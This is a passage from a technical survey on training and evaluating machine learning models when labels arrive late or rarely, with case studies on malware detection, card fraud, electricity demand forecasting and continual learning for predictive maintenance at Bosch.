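*SEED* starts with 5 to 35 months of data, depending on the dataset, in which only some apps, usually 20%, have labels. For each unlabelled app, it looks for a very similar labelled one and trains the network to give both the same prediction, rather than assigning a pseudo-label. It skips the unlabelled app if no labelled one is similar enough. Training raises the probability that two independent draws, one from each app's prediction, agree. If the network gives the labelled app a 90% probability of being malware and the unlabelled one 60%, the probability of agreement is 0.9 · 0.6 + 0.1 · 0.4 = 0.58.

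After this initial period, the detector receives a monthly quota of labels as before. With 100 labels a month, *SEED* was compared with Chen's method on the malware of the later months. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the months, where 1 is perfect:

| Dataset | Chen's method, all early labels | Chen's method, 20% of early labels | *SEED*, 20% of early labels |
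|---|---|---|---|
| Android, 2012–2018 | 0.958 | 0.948 | 0.930 |
| Android, 2019–2021 | 0.879 | 0.780 | 0.855 |
| Windows, 2019–2020 | 0.795 | 0.613 | 0.810 |

With few early labels, *SEED* was therefore better on two of the three datasets. On both Android datasets, a detector that labelled the later months' apps itself was clearly worse than one given analysts' labels, and it scored only about 0.4 on the newer apps. On the Windows data the two detectors were close, and the self-labelling one was slightly ahead when 10% of the early apps had labels.

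The noise experiment tested the delay before new labels enter the replay buffer. *SEED* flipped a share of the later labels at random, then compared immediate use of the wrong labels with waiting 1, 3 or 11 months, after which every label was correct. With 20% of labels flipped, the scores were:

| Dataset | No delay | 1 month | 3 months | 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, 2012–2018 | 0.736 | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.901 |
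| Android, 2019–2021 | 0.787 | 0.885 | 0.873 | 0.904 |
| Windows, 2019–2020 | 0.785 | 0.740 | 0.818 | 0.747 |

Waiting recovered most or all of the loss on both Android datasets. The length of the wait made little difference, although an 11-month wait tended to do slightly worse than a one-month wait on the older apps. On the Windows dataset, two of the three delays did worse than no delay, but scores varied by 0.05 or more between runs. That dataset has only seven test months, so an 11-month wait would not end within the test period.

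The experiment favours short delays because it assumes that all labels are correct after one month, when in reality some would still be wrong. On the older Android apps, flipping 10% of labels lowered the score from 0.930 to 0.848, while waiting 11 months instead of one lowered it by about 0.01. If a tenth of the labels are still wrong after a month, a longer wait is probably worth it. However, real errors are concentrated in new malware that few engines recognise yet, rather than spread at random, and a detector that waits months to rehearse those apps may miss their variants in the meantime.

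### One month's bill

*SEED* cites an estimate that an analyst can review about 80 apps a day, or one every six minutes. Suppose an analyst costs $60 an hour. Chen's older dataset averages about 3,800 apps a month, of which about 380 are malicious, so the new method's error rates give the following bill:

| Labels a month | Analyst time | Cost | Malicious apps missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 hours | $300 | 58 |
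| 100 | 10 hours | $600 | 52 |
| 200 | 20 hours | $1,200 | 36 |
| 400 | 40 hours | $2,400 | 30 |

Going from 50 labels to 200 costs about $41 for each additional malicious app caught, and going from 200 to 400 costs about $200 for each. Labelling all 3,800 apps would take 380 hours and cost $22,800.

Computing costs almost nothing compared with analysts' time. Chen and colleagues updated their detector in ten minutes on one graphics card, which would cost about 17 cents if the card rents for $1 an hour. Extracting the features from each app takes more computing, but the company has to do that anyway to screen the app.

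A method that needs fewer labels is therefore worth a lot of extra computing. With 50 labels a month, the new method reached an F1 of about 89%, the same as the best older methods reached with 400. That saves 35 hours of analysts' time a month, or $2,100. In the experiments on dated photographs, compute-heavy methods did badly partly because labels were free and computing was limited.

These quotas are hard to scale up. A large antivirus company can receive hundreds of thousands of samples a day. If it received 200,000 and labelled 5% of them, the share that 200 labels represent in Chen's data, it would need 125 analysts working every day. A company of that size may need a smaller share, since thousands of samples can be variants of one family, but neither Chen's experiments nor *SEED* tested how the quota needed grows with the number of apps.

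## Detecting card fraud: quick labels for a few cases and slow labels for the rest

A bank often finds out about a fraudulent payment it missed, because the customer sees it on a statement and disputes it, whereas an antivirus company may never hear about a malicious app it missed. Disputes can take weeks, so banks train fraud models on a few prompt labels from investigators and many late ones.

### Where the labels come from

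Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system based on their industrial partner's. Fixed rules refuse clearly fraudulent payments. A model then estimates the probability of fraud for every authorised payment, and investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards. They label the payments and block any card that a fraudster has used. The model usually retrains at the end of the day, so it can use these labels that day.

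Investigators can check only a few cards a day, 100 in most of the experiments. The timing of the other labels depends on when customers read their statements and how long the paperwork takes. According to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), card issuers limit this delay by setting a deadline for chargebacks, the reversals of disputed payments. After a set period, such as a month, the company counts every undisputed payment as genuine. A fraud that neither the investigators nor the customer noticed therefore enters the training data labelled as genuine.

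The investigators' labels are recent but unrepresentative. About 0.2% of all payments in the data were fraudulent, but among the payments the model flagged, the share was often more than half.

### Two models instead of one

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, proposed training a separate model on each kind of label and averaging the two fraud probabilities. They tested this on payments by European cardholders, about 160,000 a day in the 2013 data, with 100 alerts a day and a delay of seven days for all other labels. One model trained on the last 700 alerts and the other on 16 days of older payments. Both were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The table gives the share of alerts that were fraud:

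| Training data | 2013 payments | 2014 payments |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' labels only | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| Late labels only | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| Both kinds, in one model | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Two models, averaged | 69.7% | 65.7% |

The pooled model did worse than the one trained on 700 alerts alone, probably because the late labels far outnumbered the recent ones. Each tree in the pooled forest trained on every fraud and an equal number of randomly chosen genuine payments. The week's alerts included about 300 false alarms, which are genuine payments that look fraudulent, but 16 days of ordinary payments added about 2.5 million other genuine payments. The average tree therefore trained on fewer than one of the false alarms, and the forest lost nearly everything the investigators had learned from them.

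The averaged pair also performed better after an abrupt change in the data. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues created such shifts by joining a month of 2013 payments to a month from 2014. In the month after the shift, the pair's alerts were 13 to 20 percentage points more precise than the pooled model's on all three streams they built.

The 2017 paper extended the tests to more than 75 million payments. Together, the two models produced better alerts than an idealised model that had every label from the past week, although the idealised model ranked all payments better. Weighting the two models equally worked about as well as choosing the weights each day with hindsight. Importance weighting made the investigators' model worse, probably because it gives less weight to payments that were likely to be checked, which are also the likely frauds that the model most needs to learn from.

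These results are about a decade old, and one week is a short delay for disputes, but later papers still describe separate models for quick and slow labels. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) kept the same pair of models and added active learning to choose some of the payments to check. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* also describes one model for investigators' labels and another for customer complaints, which arrive much later.

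### Missed fraud that nobody counts

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a day, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its model flags 100 payments, and investigators find that 60 of them are fraudulent. The model's recall, the share of fraud that it flags, is 60 / 200, or 30%. But the investigators checked only flagged payments, so their labels contain no missed fraud. Recall measured on those labels is 60 / 60, or 100%.

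Researchers call such labels *selective* because the model's decisions determine which cases get one. Customer disputes gradually correct measured recall. When customers have disputed 60 of the 140 missed frauds, measured recall is 60 / 120, or 50%. If they eventually dispute 120, it falls to 60 / 180, or 33%, and the last 20 frauds remain undetected.

In lending, some labels never arrive. Lenders learn whether approved applicants repay after 12 to 36 months, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, but they never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose a model rejects 200 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 80 would have defaulted, and 40 of the 800 it approves default. The model caught 80 of 120 defaults, or 67%, but the records contain only the 40 it missed, so its measured recall is zero. Selective labels make this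 model look worse than it is, whereas they made the fraud model look better. Payments that a bank refuses outright cause the same problem as rejected loans, since customers can't dispute a payment that never happened.

### Late alarms and false alarms

If fraudsters find a new method that the model scores as safe, and it adds 100 missed frauds a day, recall drops from 30% (60 of 200 frauds) to 20% (60 of 300). The investigators don't notice, because 60 of their 100 alerts are still fraud.

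A bank could wait 30 days for complete labels and display the average recall over the latest 30 complete days. On day 30 after the change, that average includes only one affected day and is 29.7%. It reaches 25% on day 44 and 20% on day 59. A shorter average would react faster, but it still could not show the effect of the change before day 30. Castellani and colleagues found that alarms based on labelled errors can go off after the model has recovered.

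A monitor can also raise an alarm when the model is fine. Suppose the original bank flags every payment above a fixed score, and the number of frauds halves from 200 to 100 a day. The model still catches 30% of fraud and still flags about 40 genuine payments, so 30 of 70 alerts are now fraud. Precision has dropped from 60% to 43%, although the model works exactly as before. In the notation of label shift, let π be the share of payments that are fraudulent, r the recall and s the specificity, which is the share of genuine payments that the model leaves alone. Then

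precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)(1 − s))

recall = πr / (πr + π(1 − r)) = r

The share of frauds, π, cancels out of the recall, and 1 − π cancels out of the specificity. If frauds become rarer or more common but otherwise look the same, both measures stay constant while precision changes.

In real card data, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that alert precision peaked in February 2015, when the most cards were defrauded, and was low in October 2014, when the fewest were. They also proposed dividing precision by the best value possible on that day. If investigators check 100 cards and find 40 of the day's 50 defrauded ones, precision is 0.4 but the adjusted score is 0.8. This score is useful for comparing systems on past data but not for live monitoring, because the bank learns how many cards were defrauded only after the disputes arrive.

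### Counting payments before their labels arrive

Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, combine remedies for both problems. Their method keeps a running confusion matrix, here a table that counts frauds and genuine payments according to whether the model flagged them:

1. When a payment arrives, the method multiplies all existing counts by a factor slightly below 1, so old payments gradually lose influence. With a factor of 0.999, a payment counts 37% as much after 1,000 later ones.
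2. It converts the model's score into a calibrated probability, learned from payments whose labels have arrived. If the probability is 60%, about 60% of payments with that score should turn out to be fraud.
3. It splits the new payment accordingly. A flagged payment with a probability of 60% adds 0.6 to the caught frauds and 0.4 to the false alarms.
4. When the true label arrives, the method replaces the split entry with the real one, at the weight that a payment of that age still has.

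Suppose the investigators have checked only 80 of the bank's 100 alerts by the evening. Ignoring the time weights, the day's table is:

| Payments | Counted as fraud | Counted as genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 80 flagged and checked | 48 | 32 |
| 20 flagged, unchecked, 60% probability each | 12 | 8 |
| 99,900 not flagged, 0.14% probability on average | 140 | 99,760 |

The estimated recall is 60 / 200, or 30%, which is correct and available a month before the disputes. This estimate depends heavily on the smallest probability in the table. If the calibration gave unflagged payments an average of 0.10% instead of 0.14%, the estimate would be 100 missed frauds and a recall of 37.5%. The method would also miss the new kind of fraud described above, because the model scores those payments as safe and the calibration data do not yet include their labels. The estimated recall would stay at 30% while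 the true recall was 20%.

To detect drift, Prati and de Faria monitor recall and specificity instead of precision or the error rate. They reduce the weight of older results in the recall estimate only when a new fraud arrives, and in the specificity estimate only when a new genuine payment arrives. If every payment reduced the weights in both estimates, a period with many frauds would have too much influence on the current recall.

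In simulations with a model that classified 85% of each class correctly, reducing the share of positive cases from 50% to 5% lowered the F1 score from 0.85 to 0.36, while recall and specificity changed by less than 0.01. Prati and de Faria set their alarm to a false-alarm rate of 5% in stable runs, and changes in class frequency alone did not raise that rate. Such changes raised the false-alarm rate of DDM, a common detector that monitors the error rate, by up to 70 percentage points.

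The alarm is less sensitive when fraud is rare. It detected a 20-point drop in recall in only 19% of runs when about 25 positive cases followed the change, compared with 85% when there were about 250. On real electricity-market and airline records in their original order, it went off in 68% to 99% of runs without any added change, because the data were already drifting. Raising the threshold to stop these alarms left it almost unable to detect an added change.

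### How well the estimates worked

To test the pending counts, Prati and de Faria used a public set of 284,807 card payments, of which 0.17% were fraud, and a set of network connections that were either normal or attacks. They revealed the labels of all cases the model had not flagged, but audited only a random 10% of those it had, as if a lender granted a tenth of the loans its model would refuse. Label delays averaged 300 cases. They compared the estimates with a simple alternative, inverse-propensity weighting, which counts each audited case ten times because it had a one-in-ten chance of being audited. The table gives the errors, in percentage points, relative to the values that complete labels would give.

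| Measure | Labelled cases only | Calibrated estimates | Reweighted audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud, recall, no delay | −42.6 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Card fraud, recall, late labels | −41.6 | −14.0 | −0.4 |
| Network attacks, recall, late labels | −24.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Network attacks, specificity, late labels | +2.9 | −7.4 | 0.0 |
| Network attacks, precision, late labels | 0.0 | −9.0 | 0.0 |

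The estimates removed most of the error in recall, though less of it for card payments when labels were late. For network attacks, they gave less accurate precision and specificity than ignoring the unlabelled cases did. Precision measured on the audited alerts alone was already accurate because those alerts were a random sample. In one run that Prati and de Faria examined, the calibrated attack probabilities of the unaudited alerts averaged 86%, but 96% of those alerts were attacks.

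Skipping calibration can cause an even larger error. With the model's raw scores in place of calibrated probabilities, the estimated F1 on the card payments was 0.947, while the true value was 0.012. Such a low true value also shows that the model was poor. It flagged about a quarter of all payments, so the test is weak evidence about a bank that sends investigators 100 alerts a day.

Real disputes are also harder because the length of the delay depends on whether the payment was fraudulent. A fraud may get its label within days, but a payment counts as genuine only once the waiting period is over. When the simulations included a similar delay, with one class labelled later than the other, the correction was again only partial.

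### What it costs to know sooner

**Random audits** are the only remedy that can find an unfamiliar kind of fraud before customers complain, but they require many checks because missed fraud is rare. Among the bank's unflagged payments, 100 random checks a day would find one missed fraud a week. Estimating the number of misses with a standard error of 20% takes about 25 finds, or about 18,000 checks, which would use the team's entire capacity for six months.

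The bank can reduce this by auditing suspicious payments more often, as long as it knows each payment's chance of being picked. Suppose half of the 140 missed frauds are among the 1,000 unflagged payments with the highest scores. Ten random checks a day in that group would find 25 frauds in about five weeks, and each would count as 100. The bank would then check ten fewer alerts a day and catch at most about six fewer frauds, probably losing less than that because it would drop the least suspicious alerts. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues were sceptical that investigators would cooperate, since every exploratory check leaves a riskier payment unchecked.

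Reweighted audits are also noisy over short periods. On the card payments, when the time-weighted data contained the equivalent of fewer than two frauds, the recall estimate was 29 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 41. Audits cost a lender money because some of the applicants it approves at random default. In the example above, approving 20 of the 200 rejected applicants at random would lead to about eight defaults, and the lender would still wait one to three years for the results.

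Waiting for customers to dispute charges takes none of the investigators' time and gives nearly complete labels, but the fraud continues. If a new fraud method adds 100 missed frauds a day at an average of €100 each, a 30-day wait costs €300,000. The bank may lose less if it reacts to the first disputes, because even an incomplete set can show that something has changed.

Estimates from unlabelled payments take little computing and are available immediately. They work well when familiar kinds of fraud become more or less common, since the calibration probably still holds, but they are unreliable for a new kind of fraud. A bank can therefore use the estimates for daily monitoring and a small random audit to check the calibration, then replace both with the disputes as they arrive.

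## Forecasting electricity demand: a delay as long as the forecast

An electricity company gets its labels free from its meters and knows when each one will arrive, whereas banks pay investigators for labels or wait for customers to complain. The company can't check its forecast for a given hour until that hour is over, so the label delay equals how far ahead the forecast was made.

Suppose a model forecasts demand at noon on Monday for each of the next 24 hours. The number of steps ahead, here 24, is the forecast *horizon*, H. The first reading arrives at 1 p.m. on Monday and the last at noon on Tuesday. If the model issues a new forecast every hour, it has issued 23 more by 11 a.m. on Tuesday. At noon on Tuesday, each of these 23 forecasts is still missing some of its readings. Together they contain 552 hourly predictions, and readings have arrived for half of them, 276.

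A model that trains only on complete forecasts therefore learns at noon on Tuesday from a forecast it made a day earlier. With a 96-hour horizon, the forecast would be four days old. Issuing forecasts less often does not shorten the wait. *EPOC* (2026) describes a method that corrects a fixed forecaster in separate blocks of 24 steps. All the errors from the previous block are available when the next forecast is due, but they come from a forecast made 24 steps earlier.

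Unlike in the earlier cases, the newest labels are also inputs. The Tuesday noon reading is not yet part of a complete training example, but the model can already use it to forecast Wednesday. The delay limits how soon training can adjust the weights to a change, but the forecast can reflect the change within the hour.

### Tests that trained on the answers

*Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2022) introduced FSNet, a network that adjusts its weights at every time step and can recall past events from a memory. OneNet (2023) combines two forecasters, one modeling each series over time and the other modeling the links between series, and adjusts how much it relies on each as errors come in. Both papers reported large gains, but their tests did not account for the delay before the true values arrive.

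Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025), in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage*, illustrate the problem, *information leakage*, with a four-step forecast (H = 4). At step 10, the model predicts steps 8 to 11, though steps 8 to 10 have already passed. At step 11, it trains on the true values for all four steps. At step 12, the test scores its predictions for steps 9 to 12, but the model has already trained on the true values for steps 9 to 11. With H = 24, it has already trained on 23 of the 24 values used to score it. In the corrected test, the model predicts only future steps, trains only on values that have arrived, and is scored once the last predicted step has passed.

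In *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, Zhao and Shen (2024) ran three models with and without the leak. One of their datasets, ECL, contains the hourly electricity consumption of 321 clients over about three years. The table gives the mean squared error on ECL for H = 24, in the benchmark's rescaled units. PatchTST is a general-purpose forecaster, which they updated by ordinary gradient steps.

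| Model | With the leak | Without the leak |
|---|---|---|
| OneNet | 2.07 | 9.76 |
| PatchTST | 4.09 | 4.14 |
| FSNet | 5.67 | 6.14 |

Without the leak, OneNet went from best to worst. A PatchTST that was never updated scored 4.21, better than either specialised method did once the leak was removed. Removing the leak raised the error by an average of 107% across the three models, five datasets and three horizons.

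Zhao and Shen take this as a measure of how much the data drift during the delay. It probably overestimates the drift, because the leaky update gives the model most of the answers as well as fresher data. OneNet has many parameters and could fit those answers closely, which would explain why it lost so much more than PatchTST. The leak was common. *The Forecast After the Forecast* (2026) lists three other methods, SOLID, TAFAS and PETSA, that used future labels to some extent.

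### Learning from half-finished forecasts

Lau and colleagues also proposed a method, DSOF, that respects the delay. It adds a small network to the main forecaster, which predicts the main forecaster's error and corrects for it. Training uses two streams of data:

- The slow stream stores the most recent complete forecasts in a buffer and trains both networks on a random batch from it every hour.
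- The fast stream uses forecasts that are still incomplete. At 1 p.m. on Monday, only one of the 24 values in the noon forecast has a true label. The method fills the other 23 places with the main forecaster's newest predictions and trains on the result.

The fast stream gives less weight to hours further ahead. If each hour has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, the last hour has 9% of the weight of the first. Only the small network trains on these partly guessed targets, so wrong guesses do not directly affect the main forecaster. *Act Now* (2024), which also identified the leak, uses a similar pair of fast and slow buffers.

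To compare methods fairly, Lau and colleagues delayed the updates of the earlier approach until the labels were complete. With these delayed updates, PatchTST had an error of 9.45 on ECL with H = 24, compared with 5.17 with DSOF. A simple linear forecaster had errors of 9.95 and 4.74, respectively.

Across seven models, six datasets and three horizons, DSOF had a lower error in 118 of 126 comparisons with forecasters that were never updated. Two comparisons were ties, and five of DSOF's six losses were on ECL. On ECL at H = 24, an iTransformer, another general-purpose network, had an error of 4.12 with no updates and 5.16 with DSOF, and none of the seven updated models had an error below 4.51.

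The results of such comparisons depend heavily on how the frozen model is set up. Lau and colleagues' frozen PatchTST had an error of about 17 on ECL, four times that of Zhao and Shen's. Zhao and Shen had added a step that rescales each input window by its own mean and standard deviation, then reverses the rescaling in the forecast. This may explain much of the difference, since it lets a frozen model follow a rise in demand without any labels.

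### Proceed: estimating the drift in advance

Zhao and Shen's method, Proceed, tries to predict how the weights should have changed during the delay. At noon on Tuesday, with H = 24, it works as follows:

1. The forecaster takes one gradient step on the newest complete example, the forecast from noon on Monday.
2. One small network summarises that example as a short list of numbers, and another summarises the current input. The difference between the two lists is the estimated drift.
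3. A third network turns the estimated drift into coefficients α and β for each layer of the forecaster. The method multiplies the weight in row i and column j by α_i · β_j.
4. The adjusted forecaster predicts the next 24 hours, and the method then discards the adjustment.

A layer with 512 rows and 512 columns has 262,144 weights but needs only 1,024 coefficients. The networks in steps 2 and 3 are trained on shuffled historical data to expose them to many artificial jumps from one period to another. These networks stay fixed during use because the label for the current forecast is not yet available.

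The method relies on changes resembling past changes, even when the resulting conditions are unfamiliar. Next winter's demand may be higher than any on record, but the change from a mild Sunday to a cold Monday will probably resemble earlier ones. When Zhao and Shen plotted the summaries for one dataset, many later conditions lay outside the range of the training data, but far fewer changes did.

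Proceed lowered the average error by 10.3% for PatchTST and 12.9% for iTransformer, compared with no updates. A version that kept only the delayed gradient step had errors 4.9% and 7.3% higher than the full method's.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmix Drift*, refine the drift estimate. Proceed condenses each period into one summary before comparing them, which can hide changes in its parts. Unmix Drift splits each into two learned components, compares these separately, and gives more weight to the one that changed more. Their errors on ECL were:

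| Method | TCN, 24 hours | PatchTST, 24 hours | iTransformer, 24 hours | iTransformer, 96 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 57.78 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 6.05 |
| Delayed gradient steps | 6.32 | 4.14 | 4.06 | 5.99 |
| DSOF | 5.31 | 4.58 | 5.07 | 7.98 |
| Proceed | 6.03 | 3.94 | 3.86 | 5.82 |
| Unmix Drift | 5.31 | 3.92 | 3.87 | 5.57 |

Updating greatly improves the older TCN network, but even its best result is worse than that of a PatchTST that is never updated. For the two newer networks, delayed gradient steps improve results by about 1% or 2%, and the methods that estimate the drift improve them by 4% to 8%.

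In Li and colleagues' tests, Unmix Drift beat Proceed in 44 of 45 settings, by 2.7% on average. But their runs of Proceed often had larger errors than Zhao and Shen published, which weakens this evidence. Unmix Drift beats the published results in only 28 of the 45 settings. The computing time is negligible for hourly forecasts. With iTransformer on ECL, a step takes 16 milliseconds with gradient updates, 41 with Proceed and 43 with Unmix Drift.

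### Refitting once a month, or copying last week

These tests use the first 20% of the data for training and the last 75% for testing. For ECL, that means about seven months of training and 27 months of testing. The frozen model is trained on less than a full year of data and then used for more than two years without retraining.

Huang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Online Time Series Prediction Using Feature Adjustment*, object that an operator would very likely retrain a model in such a long period. They trained on 60% of the data and tested on 30%. Their own online method, ADAPT-Z, then lowered iTransformer's error on electricity from 0.1015 to 0.0971, or 4%. (The scale differs from that of the tables above.)

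Periodic refitting is the obvious alternative to hourly updates, and it need not be frequent. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that, for models trained on many products' sales at once, the best refitting interval was three to four weeks on one dataset and eight to ten on another. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) also found that such models can go longer between refits without losing accuracy, and cites similar findings for energy consumption. The main comparisons by Lau, Zhao and Li don't include a model refitted monthly, so it is unknown how much of the gain from hourly updates would remain against one.

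They also leave out the simplest rule, copying the demand from the same hour a week earlier. This rule has no weights to update and follows any lasting change after seven days. Aliullah, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Time Series Foundation Models for Electrical Load Forecasting*, tested it on forecasts of the next 96 hours. On Ireland's national demand, its average error was 3.0% of the peak, against 3.7% for XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. The rule also beat XGBoost on four of the seven other series.

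### Pretrained forecasters

Companies now offer large forecasting networks trained on many unrelated series. These networks can forecast a new series from its recent history without being fitted to it. *CLOUDADV* (2026), a study of cloud computing workloads, argues that such a network therefore has no fitted parameters that could go stale and needs no trigger for retraining.

In Aliullah and colleagues' test, the pretrained model Chronos-2 beat both the copying rule and XGBoost on all eight series, with an error of 2.1% on Irish demand. Fine-tuning it on other electricity data lowered the Irish error only to 2.0%, but cut the error for one local area by more than half.

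Drobac, Brégère and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting*, had a harder test for it. They forecast French national demand two days ahead from January 2024 to June 2026, with models fitted on data up to 2023:

| Model | Updated during the test | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, not fitted to French data | No | 1,774 MW |
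| Additive model with hand-made weather features | No | 1,504 MW |
| The same additive model | Yes | 1,280 MW |
| TiDE, a neural network | No | 1,205 MW |
| SigAdapt, their own linear model | Yes | 1,168 MW |

Chronos-2 did worst, with its largest errors on public holidays and in cold spells. It received less calendar information than the other models, and it was the only one that had not learned how French demand responds to the weather. All the models received the true temperatures instead of forecasts, so errors in actual use would be larger.

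Updating improved the additive model by 15%, even though each label arrived two days late. If the effect of weather on demand changes over months, a two-day delay adds little error, as it did for the shop when spending rose slowly. The updates use a Kalman filter, which revises a few coefficients after each observation, changing them more when they are uncertain. SigAdapt skips the update on holidays, because holiday demand is a poor guide to demand on normal days. However, the difference between SigAdapt and the frozen neural network was not statistically significant.

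Pretrained models can also improve without changes to their weights. *Learning the Context of Errors* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small linear model on completed forecasts to correct the output of a frozen network. Over five pretrained networks and eight datasets, this lowered the error by 6.3% on average, and by 8.7% on electricity. In the worst case, the error rose by 3.3%. Pretraining removes the need to fit a model at the start, but it leaves some errors that local feedback can correct.

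### When the drift is predictable

A model can make up for the delay in labels if the change is already visible in its inputs and similar changes in the past required similar adjustments.

Suppose that in autumn, demand rises by 1 GW for each degree the temperature falls, and that in winter, when people turn on electric heating, it rises by 2 GW. The first cold day is 6 degrees colder than the day before. A model using the autumn rule forecasts an extra 6 GW when the true increase is 12 GW, and the complete labels that would correct it arrive a day later. A model that has learned from earlier winters how the rule changes can switch to the winter rule as soon as it receives the temperature forecast, without waiting for those labels.

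Now suppose that many homes have installed heat pumps since last winter, so the true figure is 2.5 GW per degree. Demand rises by 15 GW and the same model forecasts 12 GW. The autumn rule's forecast would have been 9 GW too low, so the model removes two thirds of that error. Correcting the remaining 3 GW requires this winter's readings. The first of these arrive within an hour, and a method like DSOF's fast stream can start learning from them before the day is complete.

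Two experiments suggest that much of the useful information is in the current inputs. When Dai and colleagues gave their correction model only past errors, it made forecasts 0.7% worse on average. A version given the current input and the network's forecast instead made them 6.5% better, and adding past errors reduced the gain to 6.1%. Huang and colleagues trained their correction network in advance and then froze every weight. On one road-traffic dataset, the error fell from 0.1397 to 0.1196, compared with 0.1192 with continued updates. The frozen network still received information about its latest completed forecasts as an input.

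Late labels still provide information that the inputs do not. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a method that uses inputs immediately and labels when they arrive. The method became less accurate as the label delay grew from one step to twice the forecast horizon.

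## Predicting machine failures at Bosch: continual learning compared with domain adaptation

A factory often keeps making old products after it introduces new ones, so its model must still work for the old products. An electricity company's model can forget conditions that have ended for good, because the company forecasts only current demand.

*Predictive maintenance* means using sensor readings, such as vibration and temperature, to estimate when a machine will fail, so that staff can service it beforehand. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) compared continual learning with domain adaptation and several other approaches on maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch. The data cover 25 product configurations over five years, about one new configuration every two and a half months. A model has to learn from each new configuration without getting worse at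 predicting failures for the older ones, which remain in production. The machines generate so much data that it is often infeasible to keep the full sensor history and retrain on it.

Researchers call this problem *domain-incremental learning*. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) defines it as a setting where the possible answers stay the same, the data distribution changes from one domain to the next, and the model must stay accurate on every domain so far. A fixed model sometimes cannot do this. For example, a vibration of 5 mm/s might be normal when a machine cuts a heavy part but mean a worn bearing when it cuts a light one. If the sensor readings do not reveal which part is on the machine, any single rule will be wrong for one of them. A factory knows what it is making, so it can avoid this by giving the model the configuration as an extra input.

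### Five ways to handle a new configuration

Feuerriegel's baselines fall into four groups, which differ in how they usually treat a new configuration:

| Approach | When a new configuration arrives | Effect on older configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the current weights on the new data alone | Accuracy tends to fall |
| Domain adaptation | Fits the model to the new configuration, using older ones as the source | They matter only as far as they help with the new one |
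| Online learning | Updates the model on each example or small batch as it comes in | The model follows whatever the factory is making now |
| One model per configuration | Trains a separate model | None |
| Continual learning | Trains the current weights on the new data while protecting earlier knowledge | Smaller losses than with fine-tuning |

Continual learning predicted failures better than the baselines and led to lower maintenance costs, with cost-related indicators more than 40% below the baselines'. This result does not show how close continual learning comes to a model trained on all the data together.

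A separate model cannot forget, so its weaker result suggests that preventing forgetting was only part of the benefit, and that configurations also gained from sharing data. Failures are usually rare, so a new configuration may have only a few to learn from.

However, a model with shared weights can get worse in earlier environments as it adapts to new ones. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) adapted a robot model to five simulated environments in turn. With one set of shared, adjustable weights, success in earlier environments had dropped by 18.2 percentage points by the fifth. With a separate stored unit for each environment, the drop was 0.5 points. The gain from adaptation was larger with shared weights in the first environment (16.8 points against 14.2) but smaller in the fourth (9.2 against 13.1). *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that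 separate modules have to be maintained and the right one chosen for each input. In a factory, that choice is easy when the production schedule is known.

### Why adapting to one target harms the others

In the earlier example of pale and dark patches, weighting the data towards the new hospital favoured a classifier that made three times as many mistakes on pale patches as the other classifier. The new hospital saw few pale patches, but a factory whose old product corresponds to the pale patches would face such mistakes every day.

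Matching features can cause the same problem. If a temperature reading differs between the old and new products, the penalty on that difference pushes the network to stop using the reading, even if it was the best warning of failure for the old product. Training on labelled source examples normally reduces this problem, but a factory that has deleted its old data no longer has them.

Domain adaptation suits machines that change tasks and do not return to the old one. *Domain Adaptation for Robot Predictive Maintenance Systems* (2018) transfers a model from a healthy robot doing one task to a robot doing an unknown task at a customer's site, which avoids retraining whenever the task changes. A factory could adapt the model separately to each of its 25 configurations and keep every copy. This would prevent forgetting, but data from one configuration would not improve the models for the others.

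Domain adaptation usually needs no labels from the new configuration, so it can start on the first day of production, while ordinary continual learning has to wait for failures. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2026) combined the two ideas in *Continual Learning of Domain-Invariant Representations*. Their methods replay old examples and also train the network to rely on patterns that hold in every domain it has seen. The researchers tested them on domains absent from training, which for a factory would be the twenty-sixth configuration. On six datasets, including one from manufacturing, the methods beat other continual learning methods. Applying existing methods for domain-invariant features to one domain after another helped much less.

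### Elastic weight consolidation

Some continual learning methods need no stored examples. The best known is *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which makes it costly to change the weights that mattered most for earlier products. When the model trains on a new product, it minimises

L(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here L(θ) is the ordinary loss on the new product's data, θ_i is the i-th weight, and θ*_i is its value after training on the old products. F_i measures how sensitive the model's predictions for the old products are to that weight. It is the average squared slope of the log-probability of an answer with respect to the weight, which is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty.

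Suppose a model with two weights predicts tool wear as

θ₁ · vibration + θ₂ · temperature

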